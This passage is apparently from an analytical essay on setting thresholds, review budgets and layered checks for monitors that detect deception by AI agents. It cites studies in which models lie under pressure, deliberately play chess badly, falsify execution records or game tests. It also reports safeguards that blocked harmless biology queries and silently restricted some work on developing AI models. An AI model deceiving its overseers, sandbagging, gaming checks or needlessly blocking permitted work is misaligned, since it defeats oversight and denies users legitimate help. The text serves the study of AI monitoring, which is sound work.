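If a detector was trained on balanced data, its prior odds of deception are 1, and a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 99/999, a probability of about 9%. A reviewer who takes the original score at face value and treats every such case as deceptive will be wrong about ten times in eleven.

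In the earlier example, any case with more than a 1% chance of deception was worth reviewing, so this one still is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Correcting for the base rate changes only where the threshold belongs. It never changes the order of the cases, so it can't make a detector better at telling deception from honesty. For a detector trained on balanced data, the best cut-off in the example is a score of 0.16 at a base rate of 5%, 0.91 at 0.1%, and 0.999 at 1 in 100,000. A cut-off of 0.5, the default at which *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports its recall, would be right only at a base rate of about 1%.

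Developers could instead retrain the detector on data with the right proportion of deceptive cases. Elkan argues that this usually helps little, and recommends training on the data as they are and then using the detector's probabilities to choose the threshold.

The correction needs probabilities that were accurate under the old base rate. Some detectors rank cases well but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1, and Elkan recommends finding the threshold for these by experiment. The correction also needs the new base rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, shows how to estimate this from unlabelled cases. The method corrects the scores using a guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data with a classifier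 trained on balanced classes, it estimated a true rate of 10% as 14.7%. An older method, which for two classes amounts to the Rogan-Gladen correction, gave 18.1%. An error of several percentage points does little harm when the true rate is 10%, but it would be many times larger than a base rate of 0.1%.

A developer with no idea of the base rate could choose the threshold that performs best in the worst case, an alternative that Saerens and colleagues mention. In the worked example, this means setting the threshold as if a quarter of all cases were deceptive, which causes false alarms on about 37% of honest cases. At that rate, a detector would be hardly better than none for a service with millions of users.

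### When the cases change as well

Elkan, like Saerens and colleagues, assumes that only the proportions of honest and deceptive cases change, and that each kind keeps producing the same spread of scores. This can be roughly true for a disease. But an AI company's traffic also changes in other ways, because the company adds new tools, gains new kinds of customer and replaces its models every few months.

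Changes in honest traffic affect the false-positive rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that a detector's precision depended as much on the mix of honest cases as on how rare the attacks were. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports this problem with a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output. This is hijacking rather than deception, but a threshold works the same way for both. Gao set the threshold to keep false alarms below 10%, with a margin for sampling error, but the probe raised false alarms on 18.7% of new cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old, the probability of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%.

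Changes in deception affect the true-positive rate, and here the evidence is more worrying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models to recognise lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026. They counted a response as a lie if it was false and the model knew it. To find out what a model believed, they first asked it a question in a neutral setting. They then asked again under pressure, for example with a system prompt that made the model a company's press officer or threatened to shut it down if it played chess too well. They treated an answer that contradicted the earlier one as a candidate lie.

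GPT-5, given the correct answers, then judged each candidate using a broader rubric that also covered omissions and half-truths. This changed about a quarter of the labels, mostly in cases of sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Adding an opinion to a question can change the answer at random in either direction, and the original labels had counted every change towards the user's view as a lie.

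The 12 settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. Hopkins and colleagues used half the types of lie to train open-weight Gemma 3 models to answer the question "did you lie?" AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without this training the same question. More training and more varied examples didn't close the gap between familiar and new types.

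Those averages understate the problem for anyone who needs a strict threshold. If the scores followed equal-variance normal distributions, as in the worked example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 50% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 would catch only 6% to 9%. A developer who corrected the scores for a new base rate but still assumed the old catch rate would overestimate the number of lies caught by a factor of at least five.

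The pattern of transfer suggests that the detectors had learned to recognize particular settings. Training on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text helped detect models that deliberately played bad chess, and both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies told in a role. Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations, including that a model playing a press officer may not represent its statements as lies at all, which would make the labels wrong.

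A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no special training. This supports using a large general model as the judge when new kinds of deception are likely, even though it costs more to run. But all these lies came from controlled settings, and some prompts openly told the model being judged to lie, so the result may not hold for spontaneous deception.

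### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. Suppose one detector scores 80% of deceptive cases above every honest case and can't distinguish the other 20% from honest ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. A second detector scores every deceptive case above 90% of honest cases but below the remaining 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detector catches about 80% of deceptive cases and the second catches none.

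The part of the ROC curve that matters depends on the base rate. The curve plots *t* against *f* for every threshold, and its slope at the best threshold equals the required likelihood ratio. In the worked example, that slope is about 10 at a base rate of 0.1% and 1,000 at 1 in 100,000. Only the extreme left of the curve is that steep, and it adds almost nothing to the area under the curve (AUROC). A detector can therefore get much better or worse in the region that matters while its AUROC hardly changes.

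For *AgentDecept*, the October 2026 benchmark of agents working under pressure, Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's internal activity. One probe was trained to detect falsification, meaning explicit claims that the execution record contradicts. Two others were trained to detect concealment and evasive wording. A combined detector raised an alarm if any of the three probes did.

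| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe's AUROC of 0.979 is almost the same as the 0.983 in the worked example. With normally distributed scores, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 70% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, but the probe caught 18.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 1% applies to turns, not runs, and Zhang and colleagues had only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught 7 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%, and even the top of that range is about half of the 70% expected with normally distributed scores.

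Choosing a detector by AUROC can mean picking the worse one. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a probe that predicts when a model will refuse a request, rewarding good rankings only at false-positive rates below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for at most 10% false positives, the retrained probe caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made results worse at a 5% limit, so it isn't a dependable way to train probes.

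### How false alarms add up over a session

A detector that watches an agent usually gives a score at every turn. If it has a false-positive rate of *f* on each turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest session of *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 1% and 50 turns, this is 39.5%, so a company that stops an agent at the first alarm would interrupt two in five honest sessions of that length. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per turn. In the worked example, a threshold that strict catches about 30% of deceptive turns, compared with 75% at a false alarm rate of 1% per turn. The detector has many chances to catch an agent that deceives on many turns, but it may have only one if the agent makes a single false statement at the end of a long job.

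Real errors aren't independent. A session about an unusual topic may trigger the detector repeatedly, while most sessions never trigger it. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the false-alarm rate per session can be anywhere from *f* to *nf* (1% to 50% in this example). Clustering helps the company because it concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much it helps when false alarms cluster in the same sessions. The experiment used a probe to predict when an agent would give in to a colleague's repeated requests for a secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of model calls in harmless sessions, where nobody asked for the secret. If the errors had been independent, 69% of these sessions would have had at least one alarm. Because they clustered, 59% did, but a policy of stopping at any alarm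 would still have halted most of the harmless sessions.

The *AgentDecept* errors seem to have clustered much more. Independent errors would have produced false alarms in about 15% of honest runs, but the reported AUROC of 0.979 is too high for that. At the 1% threshold, the falsification probe missed 81.1% of deceptive runs, and each of those ranked below every honest run that raised an alarm. If 15% of honest runs had raised one, at least 12% of the pairs of honest and deceptive runs would have been in the wrong order, and the AUROC couldn't have exceeded 0.88. With an AUROC of 0.979, at most 2.6% of honest runs can have raised an alarm. Either a few runs produced most of the false alarms, or the turns used to set the threshold were unusually likely to get high scores.

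These uncertainties disappear if developers measure false positives over the same unit they act on. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the chance that any step of a safe sequence raises an alarm, and uses that rate to set its thresholds. Gao adds that one task can include several sessions, since many systems retry after a failure. If reviewers investigate a whole task whenever any attempt raises an alarm, the task is the right unit.

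### Judges that only answer yes or no

Some detectors have no threshold to adjust. When a company asks a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a transcript shows misbehaviour, the prompt and the choice of model fix both *t* and *f*. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors of this kind on 3,010 examples. Each example of misbehaviour came with a harmless response to the same request. The paper's definition of misbehaviour includes deception, such as fabricated references, but also insecure code, reasoning adjusted to fit a hint, and gaming a test.

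Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. On the trend line, a model that misses 10% of the misbehaviour has a false-positive rate of about 45%, and one that misses 70% has a rate of about 20%. Individual models differ a lot from this line. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best combinations of the two rates, while some other models did worse on both.

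The cost rule also applies to these judges, because a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of *t*/*f*. For the model on the line with a 10% miss rate, this is 0.90/0.45, or 2. With *B* at 101 and *c* at 1, its alarms are worth reviewing only if the base rate is above about 0.5%. For the model with a 70% miss rate, the ratio is about 1.5 and the base rate must be above around 0.65%. Below those rates, a company would save money by ignoring a typical judge, however low its miss rate.

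Changing the prompt mostly reduced misses while increasing false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required judges to quote evidence, the judges missed fewer plain safety violations but raised many more false alarms on harmless responses. The requirement helped little with sycophancy and bias, possibly because no single sentence shows that a hint has influenced an argument. Adding worked examples to the prompt also tended to reduce misses but increase false alarms.

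Training gave better results on the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. After training on insecure code, a small Qwen model's miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But its miss rate for coding tasks in which the author games the test rose from 49% to 86%. Training on sycophantic answers to questions cut misses almost everywhere, but only because the model flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. As with Anthropic's lie detectors, success on familiar kinds of misbehaviour was a poor guide to performance on others.

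### Fixing a ceiling on false alarms

Many developers avoid estimating *p* and *B* by choosing a maximum false-positive rate, such as 1%, and catching as much deception as they can within it. This approach, known in statistics as the Neyman-Pearson criterion, also ranks cases by their likelihood ratio. It differs from the cost rule only in where it sets the threshold.

A ceiling on the false-alarm rate is easier to set because it requires only honest cases, which are plentiful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs whose threshold is set using only ordinary, successful runs. With a 10% ceiling, it caught 63% of failures. About 97% or more of its alarms were correct on test data in which 87% of runs had failed, but only 25% would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. When deception is rare, almost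 all alarms come from honest cases, so the ceiling also sets the number of alarms, which helps a team that can review only a limited number.

However, any given ceiling on the false-positive rate minimises cost at only one base rate. In the worked example, a 1% ceiling catches 75% of deceptive cases and is the best choice when about 1 case in 1,200 is deceptive. When 5% of cases are deceptive, it provides 21% less value than the best threshold would. When 1 in 100,000 is deceptive, it produces about 10,000 reviews per million cases, but the deception they find is worth the cost of only about 760 reviews.

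The cost rule can also go wrong because estimates of *p* may easily be off by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The reviews will cost about 11,800 per million cases and bring in about 7,800. With the opposite mistake, the developer still makes a profit, though 27% less than the best possible. In this example it's safer to underestimate *p* than to overestimate it, provided that the value of a catch is right. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, and a developer could compare thresholds over the same range.

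A ceiling on the false-alarm rate makes most sense when a false alarm harms someone who doesn't share in the benefits, such as a loyal employee who fails a polygraph or a customer whose work is interrupted. The ceiling then reflects what the developer owes honest people, and it shouldn't rise just because deception has become more common. But some people may face far more false alarms than the average suggests. In one of Gao's tests, a text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used Slack.

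The developer also needs enough honest cases to be confident that the detector's false-positive rate stays below the ceiling. Gao calculates that a 5% ceiling at 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent honest cases. One of the tests had only 23, too few to set any threshold. The same calculation, which is the exact form of the rule of three, requires about 42,000 cases for the 0.007% ceiling in the last row of the worked example. If the detector acts on whole sessions, each honest session counts as one case, however many turns it contains.

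## Spending a limited review budget

The cost rule assumes that a company can review every case worth reviewing. Most companies have a fixed number of reviewers and must skip some of those cases. For example, a service might have a million sessions a day, 100 of them deceptive, and a team that can review 500. At the 12 alerts per analyst per hour that Erbacher allowed, reviewing 500 sessions would take about 42 hours, a day's work for five or six people. Long agentic sessions would take longer to review.

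### Turning a budget into a threshold

Suppose the company's detector catches 60% of deceptive sessions and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises about 60 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, twice what the team can handle. If reviewers picked 500 of these alarms at random, they would find about 28 deceptive sessions. They would do better to take the 500 with the highest scores, which is the same as raising the threshold until

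*N* × (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = number of reviews

where *N* is the number of sessions. If the scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier worked example, this happens at a false-positive rate of about 0.045%, where the detector still catches 51% of deceptive sessions. The team finds 51 of them instead of 28, for the same amount of work.

By the cost rule, reviewing a batch of alarms is justified when its precision is higher than *c*/*B*. The original 1,060 alarms have a precision of 5.7%, so reviewing them all is justified if a catch is worth more than about 18 reviews. But a batch can meet this standard on average and still include alarms that aren't worth reviewing. The 500 highest-scoring alarms have a precision of about 10%, but the least suspicious of them has only a 2.4% chance of being real, so reviewing it is justified only if a catch is worth more than about 41 reviews.

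This comparison also helps decide the team's size. If a catch is worth 101 reviews, the best threshold would produce about 1,210 alarms a day. The 700 extra reviews would find about 11 more deceptive sessions, or one for every 66 reviews, so the company should hire more people. If a catch is worth only 20 reviews, the team should stop after about 240 reviews a day and leave the rest of its budget unused.

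### Adding a second check

Before a person reviews an alarm, the company can run a slower and more expensive automatic check, such as a language model that reads the whole transcript. Suppose this check catches 90% of deceptive sessions and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Used alone on ordinary traffic, it would be useless because it would raise 50,000 false alarms a day. But if its errors are independent of the detector's, it will flag 54 of the detector's 60 real alarms and only 50 of the 1,000 false ones. The team then has 104 alarms to review, and 52% of them are real.

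The company now has nearly 400 reviews to spare and can use them by lowering the detector's threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.85%, the detector would raise 83 real alarms and 8,500 false ones. The second check would cut these to 75 and 425, which fills the budget exactly. The detector can be much less selective because the second check removes most of its false alarms, using computation instead of a person's time.

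*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used this design to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a silent run on a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier version used a small language model as the screen. Only about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier, but the screen still accounted for about 77% of the total computation because it had to process every exchange. A probe avoids most of this computation by reusing numbers the guarded model has already computed. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% in extra computation.

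When the target is rare, the second check's workload depends almost entirely on the first check's false alarms. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives an example from factory inspection. Only 8% of the images in its test showed a defect, but the first check had a false-positive rate of 49% and sent 53% of all images to the second. Of the images it sent, 85% were false alarms. Even with no defects, it would have sent about half the images. The two-stage design saved 5.1% of the computation, against a projected 44.6% if the first check's false-positive rate had been 1%.

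### When checks share mistakes

Two checks may wrongly flag the same honest sessions. For example, both could flag an agent that quotes an old, false test report to correct it. Suppose the second check still passes on 90% of the real alarms but also passes on half of the false ones. The team then receives 54 real alarms and 500 false ones, and 554 is more than it can review. If the company raises the detector's threshold to fit the budget, the team finds about 53 deceptive sessions a day, compared with 51 with no second check and 75 with an independent one.

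On a random sample of honest sessions, both versions of the second check could show the same 5% false-positive rate. They differ only on sessions the detector has already falsely flagged, so a developer needs to measure the second check on those sessions.

More checks won't help if they all have the same weakness. Suppose that every available check wrongly confirms the same half of the detector's false alarms, and that each check independently misses 10% of the deceptive sessions. After ten checks, at least 500 false alarms would remain, but only about 21 of the 60 real alarms would. A developer gains more from one check that works differently than from several similar ones.

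Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared the scores that different detectors gave to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the small classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all the detectors had learned from much the same examples. This is probably because the probe reads the model's internal activity while the classifiers read text. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

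The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data it used to compare them, which inflates every pair's score. It also measured correlation on attack attempts. The result is therefore better evidence that probes and classifiers miss different attacks than that they raise different false alarms, and a company looking for rare deception needs to know both.

Anthropic's final system adds the probe's score to the second classifier's, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A case that the probe scores as very suspicious can therefore still be flagged if the classifier's score is somewhat low, whereas a strict chain would discard any case that fails the second check.

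### When to ask for another opinion

A company could keep adding checks to a doubtful case, so it needs a rule for stopping. Zhu, Fung and colleagues (2010), in *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, worked one out for intrusion detectors that can consult one another. The system multiplies the odds of an intrusion by each opinion's likelihood ratio. It asks for another opinion while the probability of an intrusion lies between two limits, raises an alarm above the upper limit, and drops the case below the lower one. The limits depend on the penalties assigned to requesting an opinion, raising a false alarm and missing an intrusion.

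In the worked example, catching a deceptive session is worth 101 reviews, so a session is worth reviewing if it has at least about a 1% chance of being deceptive. An alarm from the detector raises that chance from 0.01% to 5.7%. A positive result from the independent second check then raises it to 52%, while a negative one lowers it to 0.6%.

Suppose a third independent check is available with the same error rates as the second. If the chance of deception is 52%, the company shouldn't run the check, even if it's free. A negative result would still leave a 10% chance, which is enough to justify a review, so the team would review the session either way. If the chance is 0.6%, the check could change the decision, because a positive result would raise the chance to 10%. The check is then worth up to about half the cost of a review.

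For a check of this quality, one more opinion can change the decision only when the chance of deception is between about 0.06% and 8.7%. The range narrows as the opinion becomes more expensive. An ordinary session starts with a 0.01% chance of deception, which is below the range, so the company shouldn't use this check to screen all its traffic.

The calculation fails if the opinions aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues assume they are independent and consider this reasonable if the detectors are well chosen. A company that asks the same language model three times may get three positive answers for the same bad reason, and would then be far too confident.

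Google DeepMind applied a simpler version of the two limits to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe's classification is final when its score is very high or very low, and a language model classifies the cases in between. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every case.

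### A cheap look before a full audit

When an audit takes weeks, even a fairly expensive preliminary check can save money. Liu and Shen (2026) studied this in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, using a game in which an auditor watches several targets, such as the departments of a hospital, but can't audit them all. The auditor announces a policy, and the offender then chooses a target. Before deciding where to audit, the auditor can take a quick look at some targets, for instance by interviewing staff or reading documents. This may turn up a clue, which is more likely where there is an offence but sometimes appears where there is none.

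Liu and Shen concentrate on policies in which the decision to audit a target depends only on what the auditor found there. They prove that the auditor can adopt a rule of always following up a clue without losing anything. The best policy may also include some audits without a clue. Let *d* be the chance of an audit that an offender at a given target should face, *x* the chance that the auditor takes a quick look there, and *a* the chance that the look reveals an offence. Clues supply *xa* of the required *d*, so the auditor must audit the target when there is no clue with probability

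(*d* − *xa*) / (1 − *xa*)

Suppose *d* is 30%, *x* is 50% and *a* is 40%. Clues then provide 20 of the 30 percentage points, and the auditor must audit 12.5% of the time when there is no clue to provide the rest. If a quick look at an innocent target produces a false clue 4% of the time, the auditor audits an innocent target about 14% of the time, compared with 30% without quick looks. If a quick look costs a tenth as much as an audit, the total cost of watching an innocent target falls by 36%.

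The paper also reports simulations with randomly chosen payoffs. At every accuracy level tested, the quick looks saved more audit resources than they used, even when false clues were half as common as real ones. The paper proves that the auditor gains nothing from a quick look at the target the offender is expected to choose, and can audit that target directly.

These results come from simulated games, in which a full audit always uncovers the offence and clues at different targets are independent. An auditor of AI companies can't rely on either assumption. The auditor could quickly compare a published test result with the original log as a first look, but a company that is hiding something may also have altered the log.

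### Reviewing sessions that raised no alarm

If the team spent all 500 reviews on random sessions, it would find an average of 0.05 deceptive ones a day, or one every 20 days. With the independent second check, reviewing alarms finds 75 a day. But a team that reviews only alarms can learn the precision of its checks and nothing about the deceptive sessions they miss. With the original thresholds, the two checks find 54 deceptive sessions a day, and the team's records would look the same whether the checks missed 46 or 4,600.

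The company can divide the unflagged sessions into risk groups and sample some groups more heavily than others. The table shows one way to allocate the 500 reviews if the detector stays at its original threshold. The near misses are the 10,000 sessions with the highest detector scores below that threshold. Their share of the deception is estimated by assuming that scores are normally distributed.

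| Group | Sessions a day | Deceptive | Reviews a day | Average found | Sessions each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from both checks | 104 | 54 | 104 | 54 | 1 |
| Alarm from the detector only | 956 | 6 | 96 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Near misses | 10,000 | 25 | 200 | 0.5 | 50 |
| All other sessions | 988,940 | 15 | 100 | 0.0015 | 9,889 |

To estimate the total, the company reweights the cases it finds, as Pinterest does, by counting each one as many times as the last column shows. The estimate is unbiased only if reviewers choose sessions at random within each group.

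Over 30 days, the team would find about 15 deceptive sessions among the near misses. Each represents 50, so the team would estimate a total of 750, or 25 a day, with a standard error of about a quarter of the estimate. This is accurate enough for the company to decide whether to lower its threshold. The team would know far less about the last group. A month's 3,000 reviews would probably find no deception there, and by the rule of three, that result would rule out only rates above about 0.1%, or roughly 990 deceptive sessions a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than the true 15 a day would take about 200,000 reviews with no deception found, which is more than a year of the team's entire budget. A second detector that works differently can help by moving some of these normal-looking deceptive sessions into a group that gets more reviews.

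Sampling also uses reviews that could find more deception elsewhere. The company finds about one deceptive session a day through its 396 reviews of sessions without a double alarm. If it used those reviews to follow up alarms at a lower threshold, it would find about 21 more. It could free reviews for this by sampling on only a few randomly chosen days each month, but it would then take longer to notice that the detector had begun to miss more deceptive sessions.

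### Who pays for false alarms

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only sends a transcript to a reviewer, the user loses some privacy and may never know. If it blocks an answer or stops an agent, it interrupts the user immediately. In the worked example, a company that blocked sessions on the detector's alarm alone would interrupt 1,000 honest sessions a day. Waiting for the independent second check would reduce that to 50.

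Anthropic has published several figures on how often its safeguards intervene against dangerous uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The figures don't cover deception by the model, and most count correct interventions as well as false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A rate just under 5% would mean nearly 50,000 interventions per million sessions.

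Many of the mistakes affected people with questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked and have a less capable model answer them instead. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, so biology users got weaker help while everyone else got the model sooner. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that some users also complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task.

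In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, and biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in its tests. Since many of the blocked queries were harmless, most of this drop probably benefited users. A similar figure for cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per coding session than with Fable 5 and describes this as a reduction in false positives. But the company had also begun to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked, so some of the drop came from the rule change rather than from fewer mistakes.

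Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. But their table lists 0.073% for the previous-generation system they tested, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the improvement. A two-stage version without the probe refused even less, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run.

Fewer false alarms can also mean less protection. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. These false alarms inconvenience programmers who have no interest in cyberattacks, in order to protect possible victims. A company that counts only its own losses in *c*, and not the time its users lose, will set the threshold too low.

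Hiding a safeguard's interventions spares a company some complaints, but it makes false alarms harder to correct. Users can't report a mistake if they don't know the safeguard intervened, so the company also loses an easy source of evidence about its false-positive rate. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had restricted some work on developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised, made the restrictions visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

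False alarms about developers are rarer but more damaging. Suppose an auditor examines ten honest companies four times a year with a test that has a 5% false-positive rate. On average, two of the 40 examinations will wrongly suggest that a company has concealed something. If the auditor publishes these results, the accused companies may lose customers and will have to divert staff to defend themselves, and a later correction may not restore their reputations. The auditor should therefore respond to an alarm by privately asking for records, and require much stronger evidence before making a public accusation.

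Reviewing alarms takes time and attention, and alarms become less useful as reviewers grow less attentive. When 94% of alarms are false, as with the detector alone, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If reviewers dismiss half of the alarms unread, a detector that catches 60% of deceptive sessions leads to action on only 30%. The company's dashboard would still show 60%, because it records alarms and not what reviewers do with them.

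## Why human reviewers miss rare cases

The cost rule assumes that a review settles whether a case was deceptive. Reviewers can make mistakes even when they read every alarm. Experiments on other kinds of screening suggest they will miss a larger share of deceptive cases if deception is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

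### How rarity changes the threshold

Rarity could make people worse at telling targets from everything else, or it could make them demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each effect. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the difference in average evidence between cases with a target and cases without one, in standard deviations. The criterion (*c*) is how far the person's threshold for reporting a target lies above the midpoint between those two averages.

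The detector in the earlier worked example had a *d′* of 3. A reviewer with the same *d′* and a threshold at the midpoint misses about 7% of deceptive cases and wrongly accuses about 7% of honest ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold by about 1 standard deviation, misses rise to 30% and false accusations fall to 0.7%, though the reviewer is no worse at telling the two apart.

Experiments mostly show this second pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 1% to 30% of cases contained a target with one where 40% to 60% did. People's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (Hedges' *g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These standard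 deviations measure variation between people, so the 1.8 can't be converted directly into a miss rate.

The true shift may be smaller than reported, because effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, but they still expect nearly any new study to show a shift in the same direction. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

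Some of this shift is sensible, because the best threshold rises as the base rate falls. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with a *d′* of 3 who sets the threshold to maximize correct answers will miss about half the deceptive cases. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is back at the midpoint. The low-prevalence effect is therefore harmful when reviewers try to maximize correct answers but their employer mainly wants to avoid misses.

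People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. This could matter a lot in long agentic sessions, where the log entry that contradicts an agent's report may be hundreds of steps before the report.

The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. In easy searches, some misses happen because people press the wrong button by accident, and they correct these errors if they get the chance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their errors doesn't remove the effect in harder searches.

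The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The study behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The items presumably also differed in appearance, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who sees false claims about software tests every day could easily miss an unusual kind of deception.

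### When the category widens instead

Rarity can also lead people to count more things as targets. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. The shift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid them to keep their standard constant.

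In one of the seven studies, participants read 240 research proposals and decided, as an ethics board would, which to allow. After unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Whether people become stricter or more lenient depends largely on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), each participant did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people became stricter with feedback and more lenient without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are answering "blue" less often, and suspect they have become too strict. With feedback, people see that more of their errors are false alarms, because fewer dots are blue, and they try to make fewer false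 alarms.

Caruso and colleagues found the same influence across studies of visual search. Feedback after every answer increased the shift towards strictness by 0.97 standard deviations, though the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but that result comes from only six comparisons in one publication.

The widening is less dependable than the low-prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% and 20% of displays had a target. Without feedback, people made more false alarms when targets were rare, but rarity had no reliable effect on misses. In other studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, removing feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but didn't reliably make them more lenient. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment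 with shapes, people who had done the feedback version first stayed strict afterwards and showed no widening. Widening therefore seems most likely when people judge ambiguous items one at a time, have had no feedback, and are used to a higher base rate.

### What this could mean for transcript reviewers

None of these experiments used AI transcripts. Those in the meta-analysis used medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, so applying their results to people who review AI behaviour is an inference. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same deceptive transcripts but different numbers of honest ones, so that deception made up half of one group's cases and 1% of the other's.

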